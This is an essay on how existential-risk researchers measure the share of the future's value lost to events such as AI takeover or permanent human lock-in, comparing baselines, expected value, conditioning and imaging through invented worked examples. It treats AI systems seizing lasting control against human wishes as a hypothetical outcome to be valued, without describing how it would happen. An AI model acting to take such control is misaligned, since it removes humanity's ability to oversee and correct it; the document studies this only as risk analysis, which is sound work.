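# How much value the future could lose to AI, and the baseline it is measured against

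## What it means to say that the future loses value

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes estimate how much of the future's value could be lost if, for example, AI systems took control away from people or a government used AI to make its own rule permanent. They express the loss as a share, such as 40% of the future's value or nearly all of it. The future here includes everything that humanity and its descendants might do over millions of years, possibly across many star systems. To calculate the share, a researcher has to compare what would follow the event with a baseline, which is either some other future or an average over many futures.

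Two people can agree on every probability and still report different losses because they use different baselines. Suppose Ines and Tom both worry that advanced AI will let whoever is in charge make the institutions of the time permanent. Humans would stay in control and most lives would be tolerable, but the future would never become nearly as good as it might have been. Ines and Tom agree on how likely this outcome and every alternative are, and on how good each would be. Ines reports a loss of 39% of the future's value because she compares the outcome with the average of the futures she expects, many of which are poor anyway. Tom reports a loss of 75% because he compares it with the future people would have if they governed AI well.

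The gap between them affects whether they call the event an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys a large fraction of the future's value or potential, with or without human extinction. If "a large fraction" means more than half, Tom has described an existential catastrophe and Ines hasn't.

### The loss fraction

Ines and Tom use the same formula:

loss fraction = (baseline − value after the event) ÷ (baseline − value under immediate painless extinction)

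The left bracket is the damage the event does, and the right bracket is the damage immediate extinction would do from the same starting point. So a loss fraction of 0 means no harm, and 1 means as much harm as immediate extinction.

Nobody knows exactly which future would follow a given event, so the quantities in the formula are usually expected values. An expected value is the sum of the values of the possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. For example, an even chance of a future worth 0.8 and a future worth 0.2 has an expected value of 0.5, although neither future is worth 0.5.

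Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, use "value" to mean whatever we care about. Someone who cares only about happiness can use the formula, and so can someone who also cares about knowledge, justice or wild nature, though they will put different numbers into it.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, sets out a test from which the formula follows. Write E for the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) for its expected value if some event C happens, and E(X) for its expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately but painlessly. Then C is an existential catastrophe when

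E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X))

where α is a large fraction. Divide both sides by E − E(X) and the loss fraction stands alone on the left, with α on the right as the threshold. Greaves suggests 90% for α and adds that 50% would also be reasonable. She doesn't mind the looseness, since the concept of existential catastrophe is loose in the same way. Her test always starts from the expected value of the future as things stand, which is Ines's baseline. The general formula also has room for Tom's.

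### Why extinction is the zero

Setting the value of extinction at 0 is convenient because the bracket on the right then reduces to the baseline. This zero is a reference point and doesn't imply that extinction is neutral, just as 0 °C doesn't mean that freezing water contains no heat.

Greaves defines the value of humanity's future as the amount of value that would disappear if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. This is a difference between two values, so it doesn't depend on where zero is set. For example, if the baseline is 0.5, the value after the event is 0.3 and the value of extinction is 0, the loss fraction is (0.5 − 0.3) ÷ (0.5 − 0), or 40%. Multiplying all three values by ten and adding five gives 10, 8 and 5. Extinction now has a value of 5, but the loss fraction is (10 − 8) ÷ (10 − 5), which is still 40%.

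The baseline specifies "immediate" extinction so that there is no remaining future to count, and "painless" extinction so that the measure includes only the value of the future itself, not the suffering of the dying. A person who sets the zero at extinction can still agree that a real extinction would probably involve terror and grief on an enormous scale.

The formula does make one substantive assumption, that the baseline is better than extinction. If the two are equally good, the formula divides by zero. If the baseline is worse, the signs flip and a harmful event counts as a gain. Greaves acknowledges that the badness of premature extinction is disputed. It follows easily from the total view in population ethics, on which the goodness of the world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. It is much less clear on "person-affecting" views, on which what matters is how events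 affect particular people rather than whether new people are added. People who give strong priority to preventing suffering may also deny it, as may those who think humans do more harm to other animals than good to themselves. Greaves assumes for simplicity that extinction would be enormously bad, and says that anyone who disagrees will need another benchmark. Someone whose doubts come from the treatment of animals could, for instance, base the benchmark on the intrinsic value of human lives alone. She thinks such people would still have a use for the concept, since most of them would regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as a disaster of the relevant size.

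### The best feasible future as the unit

A scale also needs a second fixed point. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) give the value 1 to a "best feasible future". If a well-informed person ranked all the ways the future could go from worst to best and gave each a probability, the best feasible future would sit at the 99.99th percentile, with only a one in ten thousand chance of doing better. It is what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well, which is a lower standard than the best future anyone could imagine.

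A future worth at least 90% of the best feasible future is called a "eutopia", or near-best future, and one worth at least 50% is called "mostly-great". Moorhouse and MacAskill attach no special importance to crossing either threshold, so going from 10% to 20% is worth as much as going from 45% to 55%, which crosses the 50% threshold.

Since no one can measure the value of a future directly, Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to explain what it means for one future to be worth a fifth of another. Suppose a person compares a guaranteed future with a lottery that gives a 20% chance of the best feasible future and an 80% chance of extinction. If the two are equally good, the guaranteed future has a value of 0.20. If the lottery is better, the guaranteed future is worth less than 0.20. By the same reasoning, to call eutopia more than twice as good as some other future is to rank a coin toss,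 with eutopia on heads and extinction soon on tails, above having that other future for certain.

The method works for any moral view that meets the conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid down for expected utility theory:

- The view can compare any two prospects (completeness).
- Its rankings never run in a circle (transitivity).
- For any future that falls between extinction and the best feasible future, some odds exist at which the gamble exactly matches it (continuity).
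- Mixing the same extra possibility into both sides of a comparison never reverses the verdict (independence).

A view that some futures can't be compared fails the first condition, so people who hold it can't supply numbers for the formula. But the conditions don't require consequentialism, because someone can rank every outcome and still deny that people must always bring about the best one.

Anyone who gives Ines and Tom's frozen future a value of 0.20 has to accept that a 25% chance of the best feasible future, with a 75% chance that humanity dies out, would be better than having the frozen future for certain. Many people would refuse that bet. If they still refuse it after reflection, and they accept the four conditions, then they think the frozen future is worth more than 0.25 and should raise the number, since there is no further fact about the size of the value for them to check.

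The numbers also depend heavily on the moral view, so two people who agree on what a future would be like may still value it very differently. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at any time live free and very happy lives, all within our solar system. For illustration, they give it 0.8 on two views that limit how good a future can be. On a view with no such limit they give it 0.0001, because a civilisation around one star uses only a tiny fraction of the resources that a larger one could put to good use.

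A future can also have a negative value, which means that extinction would be better. A person might judge this of a vast civilisation in which misery outweighs everything good. If the worst feasible future has a value of −1, an even chance of it or the best feasible future is exactly as good as extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill use −1 in their illustration for two of the views, and −10,000 for a view that limits how good a future can be but not how bad. With a value of −10,000, a gamble between the best and worst feasible futures is better than extinction only if the chance of the worst is below about one in ten thousand. In the loss formula, negative values produce fractions above 1. If the baseline is 0.33 and an event lowers the future's value to −0.33, the loss fraction is 2, and the event is twice as bad as extinction.

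### Whose future it is

"Humanity" in this literature covers more than the species *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, uses the word for intelligent life that originates on Earth. If our descendants evolve or redesign themselves into a different species, that need not be a catastrophe. Bostrom suggests that permanently preventing all such transformations might be one. Greaves adds sentience to the definition, since a successor without the capacity for welfare would lack part of what makes humans matter.

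Greaves is concerned with the absolute amount of value that an event removes, not the proportion of all the value in the universe. If everyone on Earth died, the flourishing of an unrelated alien civilisation would therefore not reduce the loss. Effects on animals and other non-human beings do count if they depend on whether humanity continues.

AI systems also originate on Earth, so it isn't obvious how to classify them. Moorhouse and MacAskill define extinction as an outcome in which the human population goes to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. The death of every human would therefore not necessarily count as extinction if AI systems with worthwhile lives survived. Greaves writes in a footnote that even if a non-sentient AI took over and humanity died out, this need not be an existential catastrophe, provided that the AI went on to create great numbers of beings whose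 lives went well.

### From lost potential to lost expected value

Derek Parfit strongly influenced the practice of judging a catastrophe by the future it removes. In a 1984 passage that Bostrom quotes, Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Parfit saw a far greater difference between the two wars, because the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago.

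Bostrom writes that to calculate the loss from a catastrophe, we have to consider how much value would exist without it. He estimates that a billion people alive at any time, for a billion years, would make about 10^16 lives of normal length. If people settle space and future minds run mostly on computers, his estimate, taken from his 2003 work, is at least 10^54 years of subjective life. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to end intelligent life from Earth prematurely or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential to develop in desirable ways. His 2002 paper already contained this idea, and Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, quotes its phrase "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

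Bostrom's reasoning here moves between how much value *would* come to exist without a catastrophe and how much *could*. Only the first depends on what people would actually do with their opportunities, and the enormous figures describe the second. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that Bostrom's definition compares us with the most optimistic potential we could reach, so merely failing to do something wonderful is already a catastrophe. They instead define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value".

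Toby Ord, one of the two, later went back to the language of potential in *The precipice* (Ord 2020), which defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves considers this essentially equivalent to Bostrom's wording, since extinction would also destroy humanity's potential. She prefers "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity", and would leave "potential", whose meaning is disputed, out of the official definition. Her working paper was published in the philosophy journal *The Monist* (Greaves 2024).

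These definitions can give a different result from a direct calculation of value. Bostrom counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, including those that would be relatively benign on some theories of value. He says that his definition does not require an event to be bad, all things considered. Under the loss formula, whether an event is a catastrophe depends entirely on the values entered.

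### Lock-in and AI takeover

All of these writers want a term that covers more than extinction, and an example from Cotton-Barratt and Ord shows why. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and prevents any rebellion through mass surveillance. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and the last humans die. The eruption causes the extinction, but most of the damage was done when the regime became impossible to remove.

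That moment is a lock-in, an event after which values, institutions or the distribution of power become effectively permanent. Ord describes every existential catastrophe in these terms: "Losing our potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures." He distinguishes a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a dystopia in which civilisation survives with little or no value. The word "bad" is necessary because a lock-in can also fix good or middling arrangements in place. Its value depends on what becomes permanent and what would otherwise have happened.

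AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control of the future against the wishes of the humans who held it. If a dictator uses obedient AI to stay in power forever, that is a lock-in but not an AI takeover, because a human is still in control. It counts as a human-controlled future, meaning one in which humans or their chosen successors keep control, whether they use it well or badly. AI takeover also does not imply human extinction. Some humans might live on under the AI systems, and the systems might create something of value themselves.

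### A worked example

The following example has four possible outcomes, with values and probabilities invented for illustration. The probabilities describe the default course, which is the spread of futures we should expect given how people are likely to act.

| Outcome | Value | Probability on the default course | Value × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-governed future | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
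| Mediocre human lock-in | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| AI takeover | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.33 |

In the well-governed future, people keep control and handle AI sensibly. Its value of 0.80 is above the threshold for a mostly-great future but below eutopia. The mediocre human lock-in is the outcome that worries Ines and Tom. AI takeover leaves a little value, perhaps from a small surviving human population or some worthwhile activity among the AI systems. Extinction leaves no people and no successor that matters morally. The example leaves out the suffering that extinction would cause, on the assumption that it is small compared with the value of a future lasting millions of years. It also gives each outcome a single value, though a serious estimate would use a range.

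The expected value of the default course is 0.33, about a third of the way from extinction to the best feasible future, though none of the four outcomes is itself worth 0.33. The well-governed future contributes nearly three quarters of the total, although its probability is only 30%.

Ines takes 0.33 as her baseline. For the mediocre lock-in, she calculates a loss of (0.33 − 0.20) ÷ (0.33 − 0), or about 39%. Tom takes the well-governed future, at 0.80, as his baseline and calculates a loss of (0.80 − 0.20) ÷ (0.80 − 0), or 75%. With the threshold at 50%, the lock-in is an existential catastrophe by Tom's calculation and a serious but lesser loss by Ines's. With the threshold at 90%, it isn't an existential catastrophe by either calculation.

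Both baselines are odd. Ines's average includes a 40% chance of the lock-in she is assessing, which lowers her figure. Tom subtracts from a future that, by his own probabilities, humanity has only a 30% chance of getting.

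## The default course as the baseline

Ines measures every loss against the default course, and the definition that Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose supports her. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which makes the baseline an average over the futures that might happen, including those in which people choose badly. Greaves accepts the definition in outline but finds "expected" unclear about which probabilities go into the average, and "causes" unclear about how an event changes them.

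### Losing value and losing expected value

Greaves considers a simpler definition that leaves out probabilities, under which an event is an existential catastrophe if it brings about the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. This "ex post" definition judges an event by how things actually turn out, so nobody could apply it with certainty at the time. If a totalitarian government used AI to take over the world and its rule looked permanent, the regime might still fall within a few years, in which case the takeover would never have been an existential catastrophe. People at the time could still call it an existential risk, since that only requires a chance of the loss.

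The ex post definition may also include too much. In an example from Greaves, someone helps a stranger cross the road. The small delay changes whom the stranger meets and when, which eventually changes who is born, and a century later the chain of effects ends in a permanent totalitarian takeover. Because the takeover destroys most of the future's value, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe under the ex post definition.

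Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange" but doesn't think it refutes the definition. It gives nobody a reason to stop helping strangers, because walking past could just as easily lead to a dictatorship by some other unforeseeable route. She also considers requiring a catastrophe to contain its own damage. That would rule out the road-crossing but not the Boxing Day tsunami of 2004, since the deaths are part of what we mean by the tsunami. But it would also rule out extinction and permanent dictatorship, the cases the term is meant to cover, because most of their damage lies outside the event, in the ages that follow.

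Requiring that the damage follow predictably from the event also excludes the road-crossing. Greaves suggests that once predictability matters, it may be more natural to define the loss in terms of expected value from the start. Helping a stranger across the road barely changes the expected value of the future, because nobody has grounds to think that its distant effects will be bad rather than good. A takeover by a regime with total surveillance lowers the expected value immediately.

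Expected value also deals well with regimes that might fall. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a world dictatorship from which humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. The takeover is an existential catastrophe when it happens, even though the final outcome is still open. If the chance of escape later disappears, they count that as a second existential catastrophe, because most of the remaining expected value is lost. If humanity does escape, they call the escape an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases expected value. They suggest that the origin of life on Earth was probably one.

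### The inequality in full

With the probabilities written out, the test from Greaves is

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

V gives each possible future a value, and p gives each one a probability, so E[V, p] is the expected value of the default course. p_C is the set of probabilities that result from supposing that C happens, and p_X is the same for extinction. V is the same in every term, so an event can lower expected value only by shifting probability from better futures to worse ones. The threshold α is still 90% or 50%. People who reject expected value as a guide to decisions can replace E with their preferred measure of uncertain prospects.

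As it stands, the inequality also covers disasters that are enormous but brief. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all. The victims outnumber the people expected to live from 2200 onwards, but they have no descendants, and life returns to normal after 2200. If there are enough victims, expected value falls by as much as it would under extinction. Her preferred definition requires a "permanent" loss, which keeps the focus on realistic cases, where the whole future is worse.

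### Evidence or objective chance

Cotton-Barratt and Ord intend p to be a set of objective probabilities. Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities, which measure how strongly a person's total evidence at a given time supports each possibility. If p measured feelings of confidence instead, a bad day that made someone far more pessimistic about humanity could count as an existential catastrophe, even if their evidence hadn't changed. But evidence also varies between people and over time, so under evidential probabilities an event counts as a catastrophe only relative to a particular person and date.

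With evidential probabilities, Greaves calculates p_C by starting from p and supposing that C happens, whether or not anyone would notice. This is because p_C can't be the probabilities that people hold after the event. Extinction would leave nobody to hold any. People living under a permanent dictatorship might reasonably keep believing that it will soon fall, so their probabilities would never reflect the disaster. If they instead learned the truth years later, their probabilities would drop at a time when nothing new had gone wrong.

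Objective chances make this calculation unnecessary. The chance that a dictatorship will last can be close to 1 even if none of its subjects suspects it, so a researcher could compare expected value before the takeover with expected value after it. But it is hard to specify which chances to use. If the basic laws of physics are deterministic, the actual future has a probability of 1 at all times, and no event changes the expected value of anything. The chances would have to come from a coarser description of the world, such as one that gives a fair coin an even chance of landing heads whether or not physics is deterministic. President John F. Kennedy was thinking at this coarser level when he put the chance of all-out nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

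However, chemistry, psychology and the social sciences are coarser than fundamental physics, and the chance of an event may depend on the level at which we describe it. Greaves thinks a defender of objective chances could argue that one level is privileged, or accept that an event may be a catastrophe at one level and not at another. She prefers evidential probabilities mainly to avoid this complication, and says others might reasonably choose differently.

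### Conditioning and imaging

Conditioning, the usual way to suppose that an event C happens, discards the possible worlds in which C doesn't happen and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1. Greaves's "Secret lock-in" case shows what can go wrong. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, life becomes grim for most people, and they organise a resistance in the reasonable hope of overthrowing it. Only the regime's inner circle knows that its AI technology has made it impossible to remove. Let D be the event that the public discovers this. Intuitively, the catastrophe happened at the takeover, and D is only when the public learns of it.

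Some invented numbers illustrate the problem. Suppose the public's evidence supports a 10% probability that the regime is permanent, which would make the future worth 0.03, and a 90% probability that it will fall, which would make the future worth 0.33, as much as the default course before the takeover. The expected value is 0.30. In 100 of 1,000 equally likely worlds, the regime is permanent, and in 18 of those 100 the public finds compelling evidence that it is. In the other 900 the regime will fall, but in 2 of those the public finds equally compelling but misleading evidence that it is permanent.

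Conditioning on D leaves only the 20 worlds in which the public finds the evidence. The regime is permanent in 18 of them, so the probability of permanence rises from 10% to 90% and expected value falls from 0.30 to 0.06. This 80% loss exceeds the threshold α of 50%, so the discovery itself counts as an existential catastrophe.

Greaves admits that someone could accept this result. Accepting it wouldn't lead people to waste effort on preventing the discovery, since they probably can't make bad news about the regime less likely without also making good news less likely. She still prefers to say that D is evidence of a catastrophe rather than a catastrophe itself.

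Conditioning causes similar trouble in everyday decisions. The computer scientist Judea Pearl notes in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* that patients who relied on conditioning would avoid the doctor to lower the probability that they were seriously ill, and people would tamper with barometers to make storms less likely. A visit to the doctor is a sign of illness but doesn't cause it.

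The alternative is imaging, which the philosopher David Lewis developed. Pearl explains the difference by where the probability of a discarded world goes. Conditioning spreads it across all the surviving worlds in proportion to their existing probabilities, while imaging moves it only to the surviving worlds most similar to the discarded one. On Pearl's account, similar worlds share the same history up to the event. When the public makes its discovery, the regime's grip on power is already part of history. So the probability of the 82 worlds with a permanent regime and no discovery goes to the 18 that have both. The probability of the 898 worlds where the regime will fall and the public finds nothing goes to the 2 with misleading evidence. The probability of permanence stays at 10% and expected value at 0.30, so the discovery causes no loss of expected value.

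Greaves uses a version of imaging called counterfactual imaging, which counts only what discovering the evidence would bring about. It excludes inferences from the discovery to what must already have been true. Anyone who actually saw the evidence should make such an inference and conclude that the regime was probably permanent. Because counterfactual imaging excludes that step, it gives a 90% probability that the evidence is misleading, which may seem perverse when misleading evidence is so rare.

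The takeover itself still counts as a catastrophe. The expected value before it was 0.33, and imaging on a permanent takeover gives 0.03, a loss of 91%, whether or not the public ever learns the truth. But the loss depends heavily on how C is worded. If C is only "a dictatorship takes over", and the evidence beforehand supported the same 10% probability of permanence, the value after the event is 0.30 and the loss is 9%.

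Imaging is disputed too, because it and conditioning give different answers to Newcomb's problem, and people disagree about which is right. In that problem, a player can take a closed box alone or take both the box and a small prize on the table. A reliable predictor has put a larger prize in the box only if it foresaw that the player would take the box alone. Conditioning favours taking only the box, since people who do so usually find the larger prize, while imaging favours taking both, since the choice can't change what is already in the box. Greaves calls imaging's answer only "arguably" right, and anyone who would take only the box has some reason to distrust imaging elsewhere.

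Pearl adds a caution about events that could happen in more than one way. Suppose taxi drivers take 80% of their passengers to one restaurant and 10% to each of two others. A passenger who hated the food at the first wonders where she would have gone if she had asked for either of the other two. Going by the overall figures, each is equally likely, but perhaps a tenth of the drivers always go to the third restaurant and the rest choose only between the first and the second. If the drivers had to avoid the first, the second would then get 90% of the passengers. "AI takeover" also covers many different events, so a value for what would follow it depends on assumptions about which kind of takeover would happen.

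### Catastrophes already known

Neither method works for a disaster that is already part of the evidence. Greaves imagines that a permanent totalitarian regime took power in 2010, that everyone has known this ever since, and that someone in 2023 asks whether it was an existential catastrophe. Given the evidence in 2023, the takeover already has a probability of 1, so supposing that it happened changes no probabilities and the calculated loss is zero.

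She replies that the question has to specify the date of the evidence. Relative to the evidence available before 2010, the takeover was an existential catastrophe, and that is what a speaker in 2023 normally wants to know. She adds that theories of scientific evidence face the same difficulty. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it. Because they were already certain of the oddity, it couldn't raise the probability of the theory in the usual way, yet almost everyone regards it as strong support. She argues that this puzzle must have some adequate answer and that a similar answer should work for catastrophes. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on a solution that nobody has agreed on. Her answer about dates is more useful because it specifies what a researcher should calculate.

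### The four outcomes on the default course

In the worked example, the default course has a value of 0.33. Each outcome is a complete future with a single value, so conditioning and imaging give the same results.

| Outcome | Value | Loss from 0.33 | Catastrophe at α = 50% | Catastrophe at α = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-governed future | 0.80 | Gain of 142% | No | No |
| Mediocre human lock-in | 0.20 | 39% | No | No |
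| AI takeover | 0.04 | 88% | Yes | No |
| Extinction | 0 | 100% | Yes | Yes |

Apart from extinction, which serves as the benchmark, only AI takeover is an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold. It narrowly misses the 90% threshold because its value is 0.04 and would have to be below 0.033. That difference is far smaller than anyone's uncertainty about what AI systems would do with the future. The well-governed future is an existential eucatastrophe because reaching it adds 0.47, more than the value of the default course.

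A sharp threshold suits some sets of futures better than others. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from Forethought, quotes Bostrom's remark that the concept of existential risk is most useful when the likely scenarios are either very good or very bad, and less useful when they vary continuously between the two. The mediocre lock-in falls in between, so reporting it as a 39% loss is much more informative than reporting that it isn't an existential catastrophe.

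### Small chances of enormous value

An average can also depend heavily on something that will almost certainly never happen, which a participant in an online discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's paper raised as an objection. If a very unlikely future would be extremely valuable, it may supply most of the expected value, and an event that ruled it out would destroy that share. The participant doubted that such an event should be called a catastrophe.

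Suppose Ines learns of a 1 in 100,000 chance of a future worth 100,000 times the best feasible future. The scale allows this because a few very unlikely futures may be better than the best feasible one. This possibility raises the default-course value from 0.33 to 1.33. An event that ruled out only this possibility would reduce that value by 75%, although it would almost certainly not change how things turned out. The mediocre lock-in, which also rules it out, would now reduce the value by 85% and become an existential catastrophe.

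Another participant replied that Bostrom has cases like this in mind. Humanity may have only a small chance of spreading through the galaxy, but much of the future's expected value could depend on it. Getting stuck before it spreads would be a catastrophe even if billions of people went on to live good lives. This argument is persuasive when the chance is a few per cent and people have some idea how to estimate it. It is much less persuasive at 1 in 100,000, where an estimate could easily be ten times too high. If the true chance were 1 in a million, removing the long shot would reduce expected value by 23% instead of 75%. Greaves allows people who don't want their verdicts to depend on such guesses to replace expected value with a measure that gives very small probabilities less weight.

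### Disasters that people already expect

This baseline has a more serious weakness when the disaster itself is likely. Greaves observes that if a bad outcome is nearly certain, it is close to being the status quo. Expected value then falls very little when the outcome occurs, so it doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, though escaping it would count as a eucatastrophe.

Suppose the probability of AI takeover in the worked example rises from 25% to 90%, and the other three probabilities shrink in proportion. The probability of the well-governed future falls to 4%, that of the mediocre lock-in to about 5.3%, and that of extinction to about 0.7%. The default course is then worth 0.079. If takeover happens, the loss is (0.079 − 0.04) ÷ 0.079, or 49%, just below the lower threshold.

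| Probability of takeover | Value of the default course | Loss if takeover happens |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.33 | 88% |
| 50% | 0.23 | 83% |
| 75% | 0.14 | 71% |
| 90% | 0.079 | 49% |
| 99% | 0.044 | 9% |

The future under AI takeover is worth 0.04 in every row. This is a small part of the default course's expected value in the first row, but about half by the fourth. Extinction is always a 100% loss, whatever the default course is worth. The value of the mediocre human lock-in relative to the default course changes even more than that of takeover. The lock-in is a 39% loss from the original default course, but when takeover has a 90% probability, it is worth more than twice the default course and becomes an existential eucatastrophe.

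The real world could already be in a similar position. In *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, Arepo (2022) points out that even the present probability of premature extinction is extremely hard to estimate. On some assumptions it is high enough to make the expected value of the future low, however good the best outcomes would be. People who define an "unrecoverable" state by its low probability of success might then have to say humanity is already in one. Arepo concludes that the line between recoverable and unrecoverable states isn't worth drawing, and would estimate expected values directly.

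One reply is to measure the loss from an earlier date, as Greaves does for catastrophes already known. Those are the extreme case of the same problem, because their probability has reached 100% and the measured loss has therefore shrunk to zero. If we measure from when takeover had a probability of 25%, it still loses us 88% of the expected value. But somebody has to choose the date, and a gradual decline may have no obvious starting point. Suppose a series of events raises the probability of takeover from 25% to 50%, then to 75% and then to 90%, and takeover then happens. The four steps reduce the expected value that remained before each one by 29%, 41%, 42% and 49%. None of them is an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold, although together they destroy 88% of the original expected value.

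Ines could also report the total shortfall, meaning how far the default course lies below the best feasible future. It is 0.67 when the probability of takeover is 25% and 0.92 when it is 90%, so the result now reflects the worsening outlook, which was previously hidden in the baseline. However, the shortfall also includes losses from causes other than takeover. To isolate the part due to takeover, she can remove that outcome and keep the relative probabilities of the others the same, which gives an expected value of 0.427. The risk of takeover then lowers the expected value by 0.097 in the first case and 0.348 in the second. This reduction more than triples, while the loss fraction for takeover falls from 88% to 49%.

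The remaining option is to change the baseline. Tom compares everything with the well-governed future, so he gets a 95% loss from AI takeover in every row of the table. His baseline stays at 0.80 however unlikely that future becomes, and in the 90% row humanity has only a 4% chance of reaching it.

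## Assuming the best possible human choices

Tom measures losses against the future people would have if they governed AI well. The usual argument for a baseline like his is that a catastrophe destroys humanity's potential, which concerns what people could do, not what they will probably do. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, quotes Ord's phrase "potential, not prophecy" and points out that a pessimist might agree with Ord about our potential and still predict that we will fail to realize it.

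To use potential in the loss formula, someone has to give it a value, and Ord deliberately doesn't say how. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post comparing the standard definitions, quotes his remark that he made "a deliberate choice not to define" exactly how the possible futures determine our potential. Greaves separates three readings:

- On the best-future reading, potential is the value of the best future that is still possible.
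- On the expected-value reading, it is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by how likely each one is given how people will probably act.
- On the optimal-policy reading, it is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best course of action open to it.

Greaves cites a note on page 301 of *The Precipice* for both the best-future and the optimal-policy readings. In the worked example, the three readings give 0.80, 0.33 and 0.70. The last figure depends on further invented probabilities, given below.

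### The best future still possible

On the best-future reading, potential can fall but never rise, since a future that was once impossible presumably can't become possible later. Greaves gives the example of someone who stays home from a party and so may permanently lose a future with the soulmate they would have met there. Similarly, an existential catastrophe would be an event that drastically lowers the value of humanity's best possible future.

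Ord seems to use a baseline like this when he discusses the expansion of the universe. Every year, entire galaxies move permanently out of our reach, which he says reduces our potential by about one part in five billion. The reduction is the same whether or not anyone would ever have gone to those galaxies.

Greaves's first objection is that events may never make a future strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom for atom. The probability is extremely small, but the best-future reading ignores probabilities, so on that reading even extinction would not reduce our potential. One could reply that only realistic futures should count. Greaves answers that whether a future is realistic depends on its probability, and once probabilities matter, it is more natural to use expected value.

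Greaves's second objection is a case she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". It resembles the nearly permanent world dictatorship that Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe, with the chance of escape set at about 1%. Like them, she counts the takeover as an existential catastrophe even though people might still escape.

Suppose the future is worth 0.05 if the regime lasts and 0.80 if people escape. Its expected value after the takeover is

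0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.0575

The default course was worth 0.33, so the takeover has destroyed 83% of the expected value. The best possible future is still worth 0.80, as before, so nothing has been lost if we measure by the best possible future. Ord wouldn't accept that result. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he says that our potential can be destroyed even when "some remote chance of recovery" remains.

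The best-future reading also gets the timing of the catastrophe wrong. If the regime later closes the escape hatch, the value of the best possible future drops from 0.80 to 0.05, a fall of 94%. Expected value falls only 13%, from 0.0575 to 0.05, because nearly all of the damage happened at the takeover.

Ignoring futures below some minimum probability doesn't solve the problem. With a minimum of 2%, a 1% chance of escape doesn't count, and the takeover reduces potential by 94%. If the chance of escape were 2.1%, the takeover wouldn't reduce potential at all. Yet the two cases have similar expected values, 0.0575 and 0.066.

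Greaves takes the case to show that potential has to account for changes in probability, which leads back to expected value. If potential means expected value, Ord's definition of existential catastrophe is equivalent to hers.

### Losing options and wasting them

However, expected value leaves out a distinction that people often want to make when they talk about potential, between a future that could improve but won't and one that can't. Imagine two civilisations, each with a future worth 0.10. In the first, people have become comfortable and lost interest in improving anything. They could change their minds at any time, but they almost certainly never will. In the second, automated institutions that nobody can alter keep the future at 0.10.

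Both civilisations have lost 70% of the future's expected value relative to the default course. On the optimal-policy reading, the comfortable civilisation has lost nothing, provided its best course is still as good as ours is today. The other civilisation has lost 86%, because the value of its best course has fallen from 0.70 to 0.10. Convergence Analysis similarly distinguishes an existential catastrophe from a future in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well.

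Someone who cares about this distinction might define the loss by the number of options that disappear. A participant in the online discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's paper attributes such a definition to the AI safety researcher Daniel Dewey, but doubts that it works. The participant argues that unless we say which options are valuable, we end up counting particles and their possible arrangements, which nobody cares about. The optimal-policy reading avoids this problem because it measures options only by the value of what people could do with them.

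Another advantage of the optimal-policy reading is that its baseline stays the same however badly someone expects people to behave. William MacAskill's approximate view in Forethought's *Better Futures* is that humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but that the future we should expect if we survive is less than 10% as good as the best feasible futures. For illustration, take a 90% chance of survival and a value of 0.09 for the future that follows. The default course is then worth about 0.08. The dictatorship with the escape hatch, at 0.0575, would destroy only 29% of that, compared with 83% of Ines's 0.33. If the default course were the baseline, a person could therefore stop regarding the dictatorship as an existential catastrophe by becoming more cynical about what free people would do.

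### What the best policy could achieve

The optimal human policy is the course of action with the highest expected value, so it doesn't guarantee a good result. People who follow it can act only on the evidence they have at the time, and they can still be unlucky. The following probabilities are invented, like the others in the worked example.

| Outcome | Value | Probability on the default course | Probability under the optimal policy | Value × optimal-policy probability |
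|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-governed future | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.688 |
| Mediocre human lock-in | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| AI takeover | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

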